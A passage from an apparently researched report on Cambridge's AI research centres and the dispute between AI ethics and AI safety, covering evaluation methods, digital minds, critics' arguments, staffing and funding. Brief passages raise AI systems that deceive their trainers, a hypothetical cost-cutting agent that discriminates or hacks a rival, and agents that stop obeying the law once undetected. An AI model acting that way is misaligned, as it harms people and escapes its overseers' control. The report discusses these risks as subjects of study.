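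So far, there is better evidence of who wants or funds this research than of who relies on it. Companies, outside evaluators, policymakers and regulators urgently need better evaluation, according to the study in *Nature*, as reported in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft suggests using ADeLe in policymaking and security audits. OpenAI has given a grant to a CFI programme on predictable AI, which supports José Hernández-Orallo, a leader of the work. Other researchers have used the scales too, as in *Scales++* (2025), which uses them to choose smaller sets of test questions and make evaluation cheaper. But there is little public evidence that a regulator has adopted them.

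People concerned with AI safety have taken an interest in this work. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, posted on the effective altruism movement's forum, a co-author of the ADeLe study hopes the method will help researchers identify which systems have the ability and tendency to deceive the people who train them. The co-author also acknowledges the danger that measurements showing developers where their systems are weakest could help them build more powerful ones faster.

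The method has less to offer ethicists so far. The paper on tendencies uses bias in assigning staff as an example, but its experiment tested a preference for red or blue instead. None of the 28 tendencies in the newer collection is a bias against people of a particular race, gender or age. Researchers could add one, since the mathematics would work equally well. Even then, a good prediction of how often a hiring system discriminates wouldn't settle whether an employer should use it, or how a rejected applicant could appeal.

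### Could an AI system matter morally?

Kinds of Intelligence also includes a project on consciousness in humans, animals and AI. The Centre connects the project with the treatment of animals and the welfare of patients in persistent vegetative states, since in each case people have to decide how to treat a being that can't describe its experience.

Henry Shevlin, who works on these questions, joined Google DeepMind in May 2026 but still has a post at CFI. His DeepMind job covers machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence. According to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role*, he planned to continue teaching and research at Cambridge part-time. His June CV, Shevlin (2026), lists both jobs and gives his Cambridge title as associate director for education. Google DeepMind has a commercial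 interest in what he studies, because duties towards AI systems could limit how a company trains and sells them.

About a month before the appointment, an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude emailed Shevlin to say that his work "addresses questions I actually face". A language model trained on what people write about consciousness could produce that sentence whether or not it had any experiences, so the email is very weak evidence of a mind. ADeLe can't settle the matter either, because a system could pass its test of understanding other minds every time without feeling anything. That test measures whether the system can work out that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it.

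Lucius Caviola, an experimental psychologist, studies how people will respond to this uncertainty. He is an assistant professor in the social science of AI at Cambridge and directs Cambridge Digital Minds, an initiative based at CFI. "Digital minds" are AI systems that might have minds of their own. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Cambridge Digital Minds*, the initiative brings together philosophers, social scientists, AI researchers and policymakers, and Caviola wants to build the field "while we still have time to shape the outcome".

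In PRISM's podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola describes surveying experts about a future with digital minds and studying the psychological and social factors that might make the change go well or badly. Surveys suit the question of how society will react, because he wants to measure people's attitudes. They are much weaker evidence on whether a machine could be conscious, because experts have no agreed test to check their estimates against, and those who choose to study digital minds may be more likely than others to think them possible.

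Several US states have moved to deny AI systems legal status and to reject the possibility that they are conscious. Caviola has argued that these moves are premature, according to AI Frontiers' *Lucius Caviola*.

Caviola's career crosses the usual boundary between AI ethics and long-term AI risk. He comes from the long-term side's network, having worked from 2023 to 2025 at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had close ties to effective altruism. At CFI he is now also course director of a master's degree in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms.

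### Third and fourth camps?

Research on digital minds addresses an ethical question about systems that may not exist yet. It resembles AI safety in its uncertainty and possible scale, and AI ethics in its concern for those whom powerful people might mistreat. But the possible victims are machines, which puts it at odds with both fields. Safety researchers want people to be able to monitor, alter and switch off AI systems, but doing so could wrong a system that had interests of its own. Ethicists may object that sympathy for machines draws attention away from the people those machines harm, or lets a company blame its product for decisions the company made. Boden's claim that computers have no needs would, if correct, remove the reason to worry about mistreating them.

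For these reasons, researchers who study digital minds could well become a third camp, with their own priorities and their own reasons to disagree with the other two. But it makes little sense to call the researchers who measure intelligence a fourth camp, because someone can accept every ADeLe score and still think that bias, extinction or the welfare of machines matters most.

Both strands show that the people who study the effects of AI don't all fit into two camps, even at one centre. They don't show that ethicists and safety researchers get on any better. Researchers from CFI and CSER did collaborate on measurement in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, but none of the leaders of CFI's work on justice co-wrote the ADeLe study or the two papers on tendencies. If those leaders used these methods in a study to predict when a hiring or policing system will discriminate, that would be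 much stronger evidence that the two groups are working together.

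## What have critics on each side said against the mix?

In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave CFI $75,080 to employ Jess Whittlestone for a year, and published a long criticism of the centre along with the grant. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, wrote the assessment with Ben Pace, who worked with him on LessWrong. Habryka said he was "not excited about Leverhulme CFI's work", but he wanted Whittlestone to have free rein there and expected other funders to restrict her more. His fellow managers also had more confidence in her than in the centre, because they had had many chances to judge her work, including dozens of articles for 80,000 Hours.

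Habryka had doubts about AI ethics as well as about CFI. He admired part of Whittlestone's paper with Cave and others on conflicts between ethical principles. But he suspected reputation and politics motivate much of what people call AI ethics. He also thought bioethicists had created boards that obstruct doctors, and that it would be "an incredible catastrophe" if AI ethicists had the same hostile relationship with machine-learning researchers.

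### The case against building bridges

Habryka wrote an addendum on the centre's own thinking because CFI would decide whether to keep employing Whittlestone and could influence what she studied. There he reviewed the article in which Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had called for closer links between near-term and long-term research. He read it as an attempt to make peace between two camps, and thought it misdescribed one camp's concerns.

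The article cited Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark to define long-term concerns. It included large-scale unemployment among them, which Tegmark classes as a short-term problem. Habryka found no example in the rest of the article that either man would recognise as his main worry. He thought the article implied that nearer concerns, such as lorry drivers' jobs, were a natural extension of long-term thinking about AI, although the loss at stake in superintelligence is vastly greater.

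Habryka also disliked the article's two policy examples. He argued that regulators who required lenders to explain automated decisions would first have to define an explanation. A bank manager might refuse a loan for a reason, but a machine-learning system relies on many correlations between spending and repayment, which may or may not reduce to something simple, such as how regularly the customer pays rent. Without a definition, companies could ignore the rule, or the rule could do damage and antagonise the people who build the systems.

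The other example was a rule that only a human may decide to kill. Habryka quoted Bostrom's doubts about it. Bostrom imagined a 19-year-old in an office who presses a red button whenever a screen tells him to fire. A human would then make every decision, but exactly the same people would die.

His next objection was political. The economist Robin Hanson compares public policy to a tug-of-war, and advises anyone who wants to improve it to pull the rope sideways, where few people will resist. Many people already pull on each side of the debate over unemployment. If people worried about extinction join one side, the other may stop listening to them, even about measures that both sides might have accepted.

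Habryka's most serious objection, which he took from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a problem can have some effect on humanity's survival without work on it being among the best ways to protect humanity. It is easy to connect unemployment with catastrophe, for example, because lost jobs could slow economic growth, which could make countries more hostile to one another, which could make an AI arms race harder to prevent. Habryka compared the two kinds of research to physics and architecture, which deal with many of the same objects but require different thinking. He concluded that people trying to reduce long-term risk should spend little time on unemployment, and that the two centres' efforts to mend the dispute might do more harm than good.

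The argument about priorities is hard to answer, because Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had not compared the benefits of the two kinds of work. The other arguments are weaker. The red button example shows that a badly written rule achieves little, which is a reason to write a better one. The comparison with architects and physics supports contact between the two fields at least as well as it supports keeping them apart, because architects need physics to design buildings that stand up. Habryka also started from the view that no government could yet pass a good AI regulation, and anyone who believes that will see little point in research on present-day policy, whichever centre does it.

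Habryka acknowledged that his review of one article could not justify his verdict on the two centres, and that the verdict also drew on other reading and conversations. He thought it was good that the centres gave researchers such as Whittlestone and Shahar Avin a place at Cambridge with little oversight. But he was praising the researchers' freedom, which a centre devoted entirely to AI safety could also have offered.

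### Two replies from Cambridge

Whittlestone replied in the comments on the forum copy of the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) write-up. She thanked the fund, accepted that there were probably some fundamental differences of approach, and suggested that much of the disagreement came from poor communication. She wrote that CFI and CSER could do more to explain their goals to effective altruists, and offered to discuss elsewhere whether bridging was useful. Pace and Habryka welcomed the offer. Pace most wanted to debate whether AI policy needs new concepts before it needs new policies.

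It is unclear whether that discussion took place. But the paper Whittlestone published with Carina Prunkl a few months later addresses one of Habryka's complaints, whether or not they had it in mind. It treats how extreme an outcome is as a separate dimension, which makes it much harder to put unemployment and human extinction under the same label.

In 2024, a forum discussion about the closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute turned to Ó hÉigeartaigh's own record. He had worked at the institute for four years and thought it shared the blame for its bad relations with the university. Habryka responded by criticising CSER and CFI. Posting as Sean_o_h, Ó hÉigeartaigh disagreed that the two centres had been bad for the world, and said both were quite different from what he would have built. He said he had been one influence among many at CSER, and at CFI had developed "one of several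 distinct programmes".

He declined to argue the case at full length. He thought that he and Habryka had differences of worldview and culture that would take a long time to work through, and that a book-length critique and response might not be worth the hours other people would spend reading them. His job also limited what he could say. He said the harshness of the exchange would make him take part less in such forums and hesitate before criticising ideas that effective altruists held dear. Habryka said that he had changed his mind about some of the addendum but still considered it a decent starting point.

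The person best placed to defend the mixed centre therefore chose not to, understandably. His description of CFI as several distinct programmes also weakens part of Habryka's complaint. If the long-term researchers mostly ran their own programme, their way of thinking was unlikely to be displaced by that of the other researchers.

### Money and concern for people harmed now

The best-known objection from the ethics side is that concern about long-term risk can draw money and legislators' time away from people who need help now. Governments, newspapers and charities can deal with only so many problems at once, and stories about extinction are more dramatic than stories about benefit claims. AI systems already harm identifiable people, such as someone the police arrest because of a false match, while nobody knows whether a machine will ever escape human control.

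Critics often add that AI companies benefit from warning of an all-powerful machine, because it makes their technology look valuable to investors and their current products look harmless by comparison. A 2023 *Nature* editorial combined both points and urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

No critic appears to have published this argument against CFI or CSER by name. Critics usually target AI companies, effective altruists and people who write open letters. An ethicist could still apply it to CFI, arguing that every article about superintelligence from a centre that also studies racism and gender gains some moral credibility from that other research, and helps to make extinction look like a natural part of the same subject.

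The fullest reply from Cambridge came from Huw Price, who had by then stepped down from both centres. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argued that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Emergency doctors already apply this reasoning when they investigate many patients who turn out to be healthy, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack would be much worse. Criminal courts instead require strong evidence to convict, because they most want to avoid convicting an innocent person.

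Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather damaged its seals, killing seven people. Managers had overruled engineers who warned against the launch. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggested that people should demand that a technology that might kill eight billion be at least as safe as commercial flying, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, based on about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year.

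This reasoning can seem to let anyone demand attention by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Price accepted that this is a fair worry in general, and said that people have to rely on experts' judgement to keep it in check. He thought it didn't apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster were far from tiny. He also thought *Nature* had dismissed the concerns of leading scientists, including Stuart Russell, without the expertise to show that they were wrong.

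Price makes a good case that governments should not ignore extinction. But people who worry that the subject draws attention away from present harms could accept this and still object to how much attention it gets. A low bar for taking a risk seriously doesn't settle how many researchers should work on it, or what to do if each new one leaves a present harm unstudied. Price answered this objection more briefly, arguing that regulators have to deal with both kinds of risk, that present decisions constrain later ones, and that limited money is a reason for a joined-up approach, since specialists working separately may waste effort. He named CFI as a group that had set out to include both.

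CFI's history provides partial evidence on whether one concern takes money from the other. The proposal that won the Leverhulme grant came from CSER, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's rough estimate is that by 2025 about three-quarters of CFI's staff worked on something other than advanced AI. So at CFI, concern about the far future seems to have brought in money for other subjects, including AI ethics. The critics may have a stronger case about newspaper coverage and government time, which this evidence doesn't cover.

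### Cave's objection to "intelligence"

Stephen Cave, then CFI's executive director, criticised one of the founding ideas of long-term AI research in *The Problem with Intelligence*, a 2020 paper for the AIES conference. He argued that intelligence has never been a neutral measure of ability. Men cited their supposedly superior intelligence to justify ruling women, and European powers cited theirs to justify ruling colonies. Scientists later claimed to have measured such differences between races, and advocates of eugenics used the results to argue about who should have children.

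Cave thought this history still affected how people talk about AI. It encourages them to treat intelligence as the most valuable human quality, which may make the technology industry less welcoming to groups long called unintelligent. It supports the hope that a clever enough machine will give people mastery over nature. It also affects which workers people worry about, because they associate intelligence with the professions.

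His final point, on existential risk, is that if people have learned that the more intelligent are entitled to rule, or will inevitably do so, they will expect a superintelligent machine to rule them. On this account, part of the fear of superintelligence comes from an old justification for empire, and those who benefited from that justification have the most reason to fear a machine more intelligent than they are.

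A safety researcher can reply that the origin of a fear doesn't show whether it is justified. Colonial officials were wrong to say that intelligence gave them a right to rule, but a machine could do harm without such a right. Price had already described the danger in terms of what a machine can control, and his example of the automated furniture factory doesn't depend on ranking minds, so Cave's criticism barely affects this version of the worry.

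Price's comparison between humanity's possible future and the present position of gorillas treats intelligence as a single quantity that gives power to whoever has the most of it. In light of Cave's work, anyone who relies on this comparison should explain which abilities would give a machine power, and how. Researchers in the Kinds of Intelligence project were already replacing the single scale with separate measurements, though for their own scientific reasons.

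Price and Cave were running CFI together when Cave's paper came out, and they disagreed about whether intelligence explains domination or is mainly used to excuse it. Neither seems to have answered the other in print. A written exchange could have been useful to both fields, because the question bears on how likely a machine takeover is and how people should talk about it.

### Cremer and Kemp on whose future to protect

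Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticised the study of existential risk from much closer to the field. Luke Kemp was a researcher at CSER and Carla Zoe Cremer was at Oxford, so neither wrote as a member of CFI's ethics programmes. Cremer (2023), in *How effective altruists ignored risk*, recalled that by 2021 she and Kemp thought much of the field's methodology "made no sense". They hoped criticism would make room for other approaches in a field that effective altruists funded and dominated.

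Cremer and Kemp objected to what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they considered the original and most influential approach to existential risk. It combines transhumanism, the hope that technology will take people beyond their biological limits; total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest possible sum of wellbeing; and strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. They argued that researchers had built the approach's values into supposedly neutral definitions.

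Many researchers count a permanent failure to fulfil humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies. If that potential means filling the galaxy with happy people, a peaceful farming society that lasted a million years would count as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality may not abhor a future without industry.

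Researchers' values can also narrow the remedies they consider. Those who assume that nobody can stop technological progress tend to recommend speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp asked why this should be easier than banning the dangerous ones. They were also alarmed by Bostrom's discussion of a world where new technology lets small groups destroy civilisation and extreme surveillance might be one of the few defences. An authoritarian government could take over such a system. They wanted researchers to study how many weaknesses combine to produce a disaster, to state their values openly, and to give the public more say over which risks to run.

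Several readers thought Cremer and Kemp's criticism was unfair to Bostrom, who had presented the dangerous world as a hypothesis and described how despots might abuse surveillance. Cremer answered that Bostrom had published the idea in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and that what mattered was how readers would interpret it. She was right that a policymaker might miss his caveats, but that was a reason for her and Kemp to report them.

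Another commenter, who recommends grants, made a more damaging objection, which is that people can reject the techno-utopian approach entirely and still reach similar priorities. Someone might want eight billion ordinary humans to live happily on Earth for the next 100,000 years, but give each future generation only 1% of the weight of the present one. If a generation lasts 80 years, that period contains 1,250 generations, which together count for as much as twelve and a half present populations. Preventing extinction would therefore still be extremely important to this person.

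The calculation shows that concern about extinction doesn't depend on hopes of settling the galaxy. It doesn't settle who should decide how to prevent extinction, or how much freedom people should give up to prevent it. Those were among Cremer and Kemp's main questions, and they resemble the questions AI ethicists ask about a hiring system or a police camera.

### How colleagues responded

Cremer and Kemp published the 28th version of their paper after more than 20 people had reviewed drafts. They chose about half of the reviewers because they expected them to disagree. In the forum post announcing the paper, Cremer wrote that many effective altruists had helped improve it but others had tried to prevent its publication. Some senior scholars feared that funders close to effective altruism would punish the authors and their institutions. CSER took money from such funders, so the fear could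 have discouraged criticism there even if it was mistaken.

It may well have been mistaken. Will MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, apologised to the authors for what they had been through and offered to help find funding for serious criticism. A commenter from Open Philanthropy wrote that anyone who had warned them of the foundation's displeasure had not spoken for the foundation. These assurances came only after publication, too late to help the authors decide whether to go ahead.

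Ó hÉigeartaigh read a draft of *Democratising Risk*. According to an account in the discussion beneath the paper, he called it polemical and advised its authors to concentrate on one section but also to compare the techno-utopian approach with its alternatives, requests they found contradictory. He posted only briefly in that discussion, saying that he was on leave and had not read the final version, which he imagined was greatly improved.

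CSER researchers later gave the paper a more considered answer. Beard and Hobson (2024) reprinted it as the second chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*. In their introduction, they accepted that the field still focuses "arguably disproportionately" on hazards from technologies that many of its researchers want to develop, including AI. They also accepted that much of the research still rests on shared commitments in ethics and in reasoning about probability that the study of existential risk does not require. They said the next chapter, whose authors include Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Martin Rees, helps meet some of Cremer and Kemp's goals by examining the weaknesses that different disasters have in common.

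The exchange seems to have worked, since colleagues read the criticism, argued with it, conceded part of it and gave it a prominent place in their own book. The book also reprints a paper that Cremer wrote with Whittlestone on early warning signs for the democratic governance of AI, so at least one critic had worked directly with someone from CFI. But almost everyone in the exchange studied catastrophic risk. Beard and Hobson included no chapter by Cave or by the researchers who led CFI's work on race and gender, even though *Democratising Risk* and Cave's paper on intelligence are both about whose values have shaped the idea of a dangerous future.

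## How did the arrangement fare after the quarrel became public in 2023?

Cremer and Kemp had argued mainly with other specialists, but in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development brought the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety into the newspapers. Timnit Gebru was among the ethics researchers who called warnings like the letter's a distraction.

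The institute behind the letter was helping to pay for CSER's new director, Matthew Connelly, which gave CSER a financial tie to one side. *CSER new Director* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2023) identifies Connelly as a historian at Columbia University. Despite the funding, there seems to have been no public row between the two centres. The best record of how the quarrel looked from Cambridge comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was CSER's interim director until Connelly arrived and then concentrated on AI governance and safety.

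### Ó hÉigeartaigh's note of caution

On 7 June 2023 Ó hÉigeartaigh published *A note of caution about recent AI risk coverage* on the effective altruism forum. He feared that people who warned about extinction had succeeded too soon. Leading scientists, company heads and politicians had begun to take the danger seriously in public, and people outside the field were getting the impression that it was very close. He could not rule out AI capable of causing extinction within ten years, but his own guess was nearer 15 to 40 years.

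If he was right, the world might reach 2028 with no sign of catastrophe. AI would have brought many benefits and many of the harms ethicists were predicting, and politicians who had risked their reputations by talking about extinction would look silly. Safety researchers would then struggle to persuade anyone, just as the danger was becoming acute.

He advised them to admit that nobody knew when such AI would arrive and not to gloat over winning the public debate. He also told them not to antagonise ethicists needlessly, since by 2028 the ethicists might well appear to have been right. He wanted the two groups to work together in areas where their proposals overlapped, such as outside testing of AI systems, licensing, legal liability, oversight of powerful companies and international regulators. Avin and Belfield, his colleagues at CSER, commented on a draft.

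One reader replied that even if transformative AI took another 20 or 30 years, AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that few people would accuse anyone of crying wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument, and AI's progress since then has made it stronger. His case for joint work on regulation still holds, because outside testing is useful no matter when a catastrophe might come. His argument for courtesy is less secure because it depends partly on a forecast of who will look right in 2028. An ethicist might also notice that he valued good relations largely because they would help safety researchers, although he was writing for effective altruists and naturally appealed to their aims.

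### Asked for examples

In *James Herbert's Quick takes*, Herbert (2023) alerted the same forum that September to a critical Politico article about effective altruists' influence on British politics. One commenter suggested that safety researchers should help ethicists achieve their goals. Another, David Mathers, asked whether anyone had seen encouraging examples, because some prominent ethicists seemed to think effective altruists were literally fascists.

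Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that only some ethicists were hostile, and that AI ethics was at least as divided as effective altruism. He suggested outside oversight of big technology companies as a shared goal, and linked to a statement in which the AI Now Institute called for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI. He thought the statement could almost have come from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone had put the two organisations in different parts of their chart, so this was a good example of groups with different priorities agreeing on a rule.

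Mathers accepted that there were plenty of sensible ethicists to work with, but doubted that cooperation would win over the harshest critics. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed, and said he had similar conversations with the ethicists he worked with, because a few hard-core safety researchers would always consider work on justice and bias "a trivial waste of time". He thought neither side needed to convince everyone if there was a core of cooperative work.

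He then listed some of this work, including the FAccT paper on harms from increasingly independent systems, his own papers with Cave, Belfield's new collaboration with McInerney, and Whittlestone's online discussions with the philosopher Seth Lazar. He replied to Mathers within 15 minutes, so he may have forgotten other examples, but few people were better placed to know of any, and the list is thin. The paper with Cave that he linked to was five years old, Whittlestone had left Cambridge two years earlier, and Belfield and McInerney appear never to have published together. The examples suggest goodwill among a few people more than regular joint research.

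Other commenters disagreed about how much goodwill there was. JWS called the collaboration between Belfield and McInerney "extremely promising", but thought that many left-wing ethicists saw themselves as competing directly with safety researchers for attention and power. JWS had seen hardly any hostility from safety researchers towards ethicists, but admitted that this might be a biased sample. Remmelt replied that ethicists had a reason to be angry, because safety researchers had mixed with the big AI companies and contributed to the general-purpose models that ethicists were now criticising. Remmelt also argued that ethicists resorted to public criticism because they had less influence over those companies than safety researchers did.

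Remmelt's explanation fits the regret Ó hÉigeartaigh later expressed about lending credibility to OpenAI. It also suggests that counting insults is a poor way to decide which side started the quarrel. A third commenter, quinn, thought people were paying too much attention to angry Twitter users and had seen no evidence that most FAccT attendees were hostile.

Chris Leong, another reader, asked Ó hÉigeartaigh to write a separate post listing ways for the two communities to collaborate, but he seems not to have written one. Effective altruists and safety researchers did nearly all the talking under Herbert's post. Nobody from CFI's work on race or gender joined in to say whether they wanted the help.

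### One institute, three centres

The University of Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) on 21 November 2023, with Cave as its director. The institute brought together CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which builds AI systems around people's needs. One of that centre's doctoral students, for example, was developing software that lets people with severe motor disabilities type with their eyes.

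In the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, Anna Korhonen, who directed the third centre, hoped to combine its understanding of algorithms with the other centres' expertise in ethics. Cave likewise spoke of having the engineering of new technology and the ethics behind it "under one umbrella". The institute's leaders were therefore mainly trying to bring people who build AI closer to people who study its effects. Neither mentioned the quarrel between ethics and safety, although the open letter had appeared only eight months earlier. Cave did speak about both concerns. He wanted researchers to plan for worst cases, and argued that regulators needed to know how AI might work five or ten years ahead or they would regulate obsolete technology. This is close to the "mid-term" research that Prunkl and Whittlestone had recommended.

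Dorian Peters, a designer and an associate director of CFI, came closest to addressing the quarrel. She said that academia "can be riddled with tribalism at times, but we just don't have that", and that she had never had colleagues so "automatically respectful" of one another's methods. She hoped the institute would integrate the centres further and set an example of "productive pluralism".

Peters worked at CFI and could see how colleagues treated one another, so her remark is some evidence that the public quarrel had not damaged relations inside the centre. But she made it in publicity for a launch, where nobody would expect an associate director to complain about colleagues. She was also talking about respect between disciplines, and a philosopher can respect a designer's methods without agreeing about whether work on extinction risk deserves more money than work on discrimination. It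 is also easier for the two groups to stay on good terms when each has its own programme and grants, because they seldom have to make decisions together.

The Institute for Technology and Humanity makes a stronger claim on its *About* page, that putting the centres in one place "fosters collaboration". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) describes a mission to "integrate rather than separate" knowledge from different disciplines. These statements show what the leaders intended, or at least what they wanted outsiders to believe, but neither includes figures for joint projects before and after the launch.

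The centres stayed separate, each keeping its name, director and subjects, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence called the other two its "sister centres". BBC News' *Cambridge University launches Institute for Technology and Humanity* mentioned research that included design toolkits for ethical AI, computer vision that could help self-driving cars spot hidden pedestrians, and a study of how volcanoes affect global communications, each of which a single centre could have done alone.

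Joint papers are a better test. AI:FAR's list includes six papers and reports with authors from both sides, and only the one on computing power came out after the institute's launch. It appeared in February 2024, less than three months after the launch, so most of the work must predate the institute. The list runs to late 2025, and there is no sign yet that the institute has made such papers more common, though two years may be too short for new colleagues to start and publish a project.

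### New directors

Connelly came to CSER with a lifelong interest in nuclear war and a plan to write a history of the end of the world. He thought people could learn about governing AI from the early days of nuclear weapons, if governments would declassify the records. His post was meant to last five years, but S.M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, replaced him as director after twenty months, in March 2025. It is unclear why he left so soon.

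Amadae also studies nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*, she had already written with Avin about machine learning and nuclear weapons, and had developed an online simulation of how systemic discrimination can arise. Discrimination is central to AI ethics, so she has more in common with CFI's researchers on justice than her job title suggests. But CSER has not become mainly an AI centre under her. The University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* includes a May 2026 announcement of an open course on nuclear weapons that CSER had helped to launch.

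The change at CFI was larger. It had started as a proposal from a centre for existential risk, and ten years later, in 2026, Rachel Adams, who made her name studying inequality, became its executive director. Adams wrote *The New Empire of AI*, a book on global inequality, and helped to lead the drafting of the African Union's AI strategy. According to Globethics' *Rachel Adams*, her research covers decolonisation, gender and human rights. Cave remained CFI's academic director and co-directed ITH with Korhonen.

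Adams's appointment may not be a lasting change of direction, however. The University of Cambridge advertised a post with the same title and duties in *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity*. The post was for three days a week for one year from 1 January 2026, to provide cover while the academic director helped to run ITH. This is probably the post Adams took, and if so, her appointment was due to end around the end of 2026.

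### Who left and who arrived

The most important departure from AI:FAR was Whittlestone's, before the quarrel became public. She had been the programme's deputy director and now heads AI policy at a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Dr Jess Whittlestone*. Matthijs Maas is now only an associate fellow of CFI. Shevlin's post has been part-time since he joined Google DeepMind. By July 2026 the university was calling Peters CFI's director of education, so she had probably taken over some of Shevlin's work.

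It is harder to tell what happened to Belfield and McInerney, the two leaders of the Global Politics of AI project. Belfield, who joined CSER in January 2017, has also been studying for a doctorate at Oxford. Neither is among the 27 academics whom the Institute for Technology and Humanity listed in 2026. The list also omits Shevlin and two assistant professors at CSER, so a missing name is poor evidence that someone has left. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Kerry McInerney* still describes her as a senior research fellow at CFI.

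None of the known moves seems to have been prompted by hostile colleagues. Whittlestone went into policy and Shevlin took a job at an AI company, which fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaint that universities were losing people to industry. Ó hÉigeartaigh stayed and was still directing AI:FAR in 2026.

In October 2025 the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced six new faculty members, two at each centre. Their subjects don't closely follow the old division. At CSER, Alexandru Marcoci studies how AI affects social and democratic institutions, which would once have seemed a subject for CFI, while Charlotte Hammer works on infectious disease. Umang Bhatt, at the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, has tried to make AI systems transparent, fair and accountable. CFI appointed Peters, who designs technology for health and wellbeing, and Caviola, who studies digital minds. All six were to teach that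 year, so the institute's students could learn about both AI ethics and long-term risk even if the new staff never worked together.

### Law-following AI

CFI's clearest recent attempt to bring different researchers together is a series of workshops on how to make AI agents obey human laws. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, the Institute for Law & AI held the first in Cambridge in August 2025, with support from CFI and ARIA, a British government research agency. More than forty scholars attended. CFI co-hosted the second at Jesus College, Cambridge, from 10 to 12 June 2026, and the organisers planned for about a hundred attendees.

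An AI agent acts for its user, for instance by sending messages, moving money or hiring staff. Suppose a company tells one to cut costs as far as it can. The agent might reject every job applicant who would need time off for medical treatment, or break into a rival's computers to copy its designs. Both are illegal in many countries. An agent that reliably followed the law would do neither, which would please both an ethicist worried about discrimination and a safety researcher worried about systems that pursue a goal by any available means.

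The Institute for Law & AI's *[Closed] Workshop on Law-Following AI 2026* lists some of the hard questions that remain. Researchers have to decide which laws an agent should follow, how strictly it should follow them, how it should judge whether an action is likely to be illegal, and where the law should require law-following agents. A human employee who is unsure about a rule can ask a lawyer or take a small risk. But an agent that stopped at every doubtful case would be of little use, and one that took small risks millions of times would often break the law.

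The idea resembles the agreements that Stix and Maas had recommended, in which people support a rule for different reasons. Maas had also co-written the first workshop's proceedings. The idea shares the weakness they acknowledged, which is that people's reasons matter again in cases the agreement doesn't cover. If a border agency lawfully used AI to follow refugees, an agent that obeyed the law perfectly would not address an ethicist's objection. A safety researcher would still want to know whether the agent would keep obeying once it could avoid detection.

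The workshops are good evidence that CFI was still working on the control of advanced AI in 2026, but weaker evidence that its own ethicists and safety researchers work together. The organisers invited scholars of law and AI, and the link with CFI is largely through Christoph Winter. He is an assistant professor of law and AI at CFI and the founding director of the Institute for Law & AI, according to Hack the Law's *Law-Following AI*.

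### After the Leverhulme grant

CFI's ten-year Leverhulme grant should have run out in about October 2026 unless the trust extended it. Neither CFI nor the university seems to have announced a replacement of similar size. The Mercator grant for work on justice has less than a year left.

The university appears to be planning on a mixture of smaller funding sources. Its advertisement for an executive director listed fundraising among the duties, along with overseeing a "growing portfolio of teaching programmes", and it still asks companies and philanthropists for money. Some researchers bring their own fellowships. Students pay fees, and according to Peters, the master's courses had attracted people from most of the big technology companies, city councils and the health service by 2023.

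If CFI relies more on teaching, it may come to study more ethics, since both of its master's degrees have ethics in their titles. In a July 2026 advertisement for a *Teaching Associate in AI and Society/Ethics*, the University of Cambridge preferred applicants in fields such as the political economy, anthropology and sociology of AI, including work on gender, race, colonialism and disability. The post was only one year's cover and the university left the subject open, but a specialist in loss of control could reasonably have felt that the job was meant for someone else.

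CFI has also lost Oxford, the partner most closely associated with existential risk, where Bostrom led the original spoke. Its remaining partner universities are Imperial College London and Berkeley. Together with Adams's appointment, Oxford's departure suggests that CFI's leadership and teaching have moved further towards ethics since 2023. The evidence on research is more mixed, because AI:FAR has kept its director and CFI has added people who work on the law of AI agents and on digital minds.

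The end of the Leverhulme grant could matter more than any of these appointments. CFI's leaders could spend that money on AI ethics, long-term risk, or a joint project that no specialised funder would have chosen. If fees and project grants replace it, the centre can probably keep teaching ethics, but AI:FAR will have to raise more of its money from funders who, by Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, have lost interest in academic work on AI safety.

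## Is the separation at Cambridge smaller than in the field as a whole?

Six joint papers is a small number, but whether Cambridge did well or badly depends on how often ethicists and safety researchers write together elsewhere. Two recent studies allow a rough comparison. One maps co-authorship, and the other examines whether researchers on each side discuss the other side's ideas. The comparison is rough because both studies leave out most of what CFI publishes.

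### Mapping who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general. The others are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

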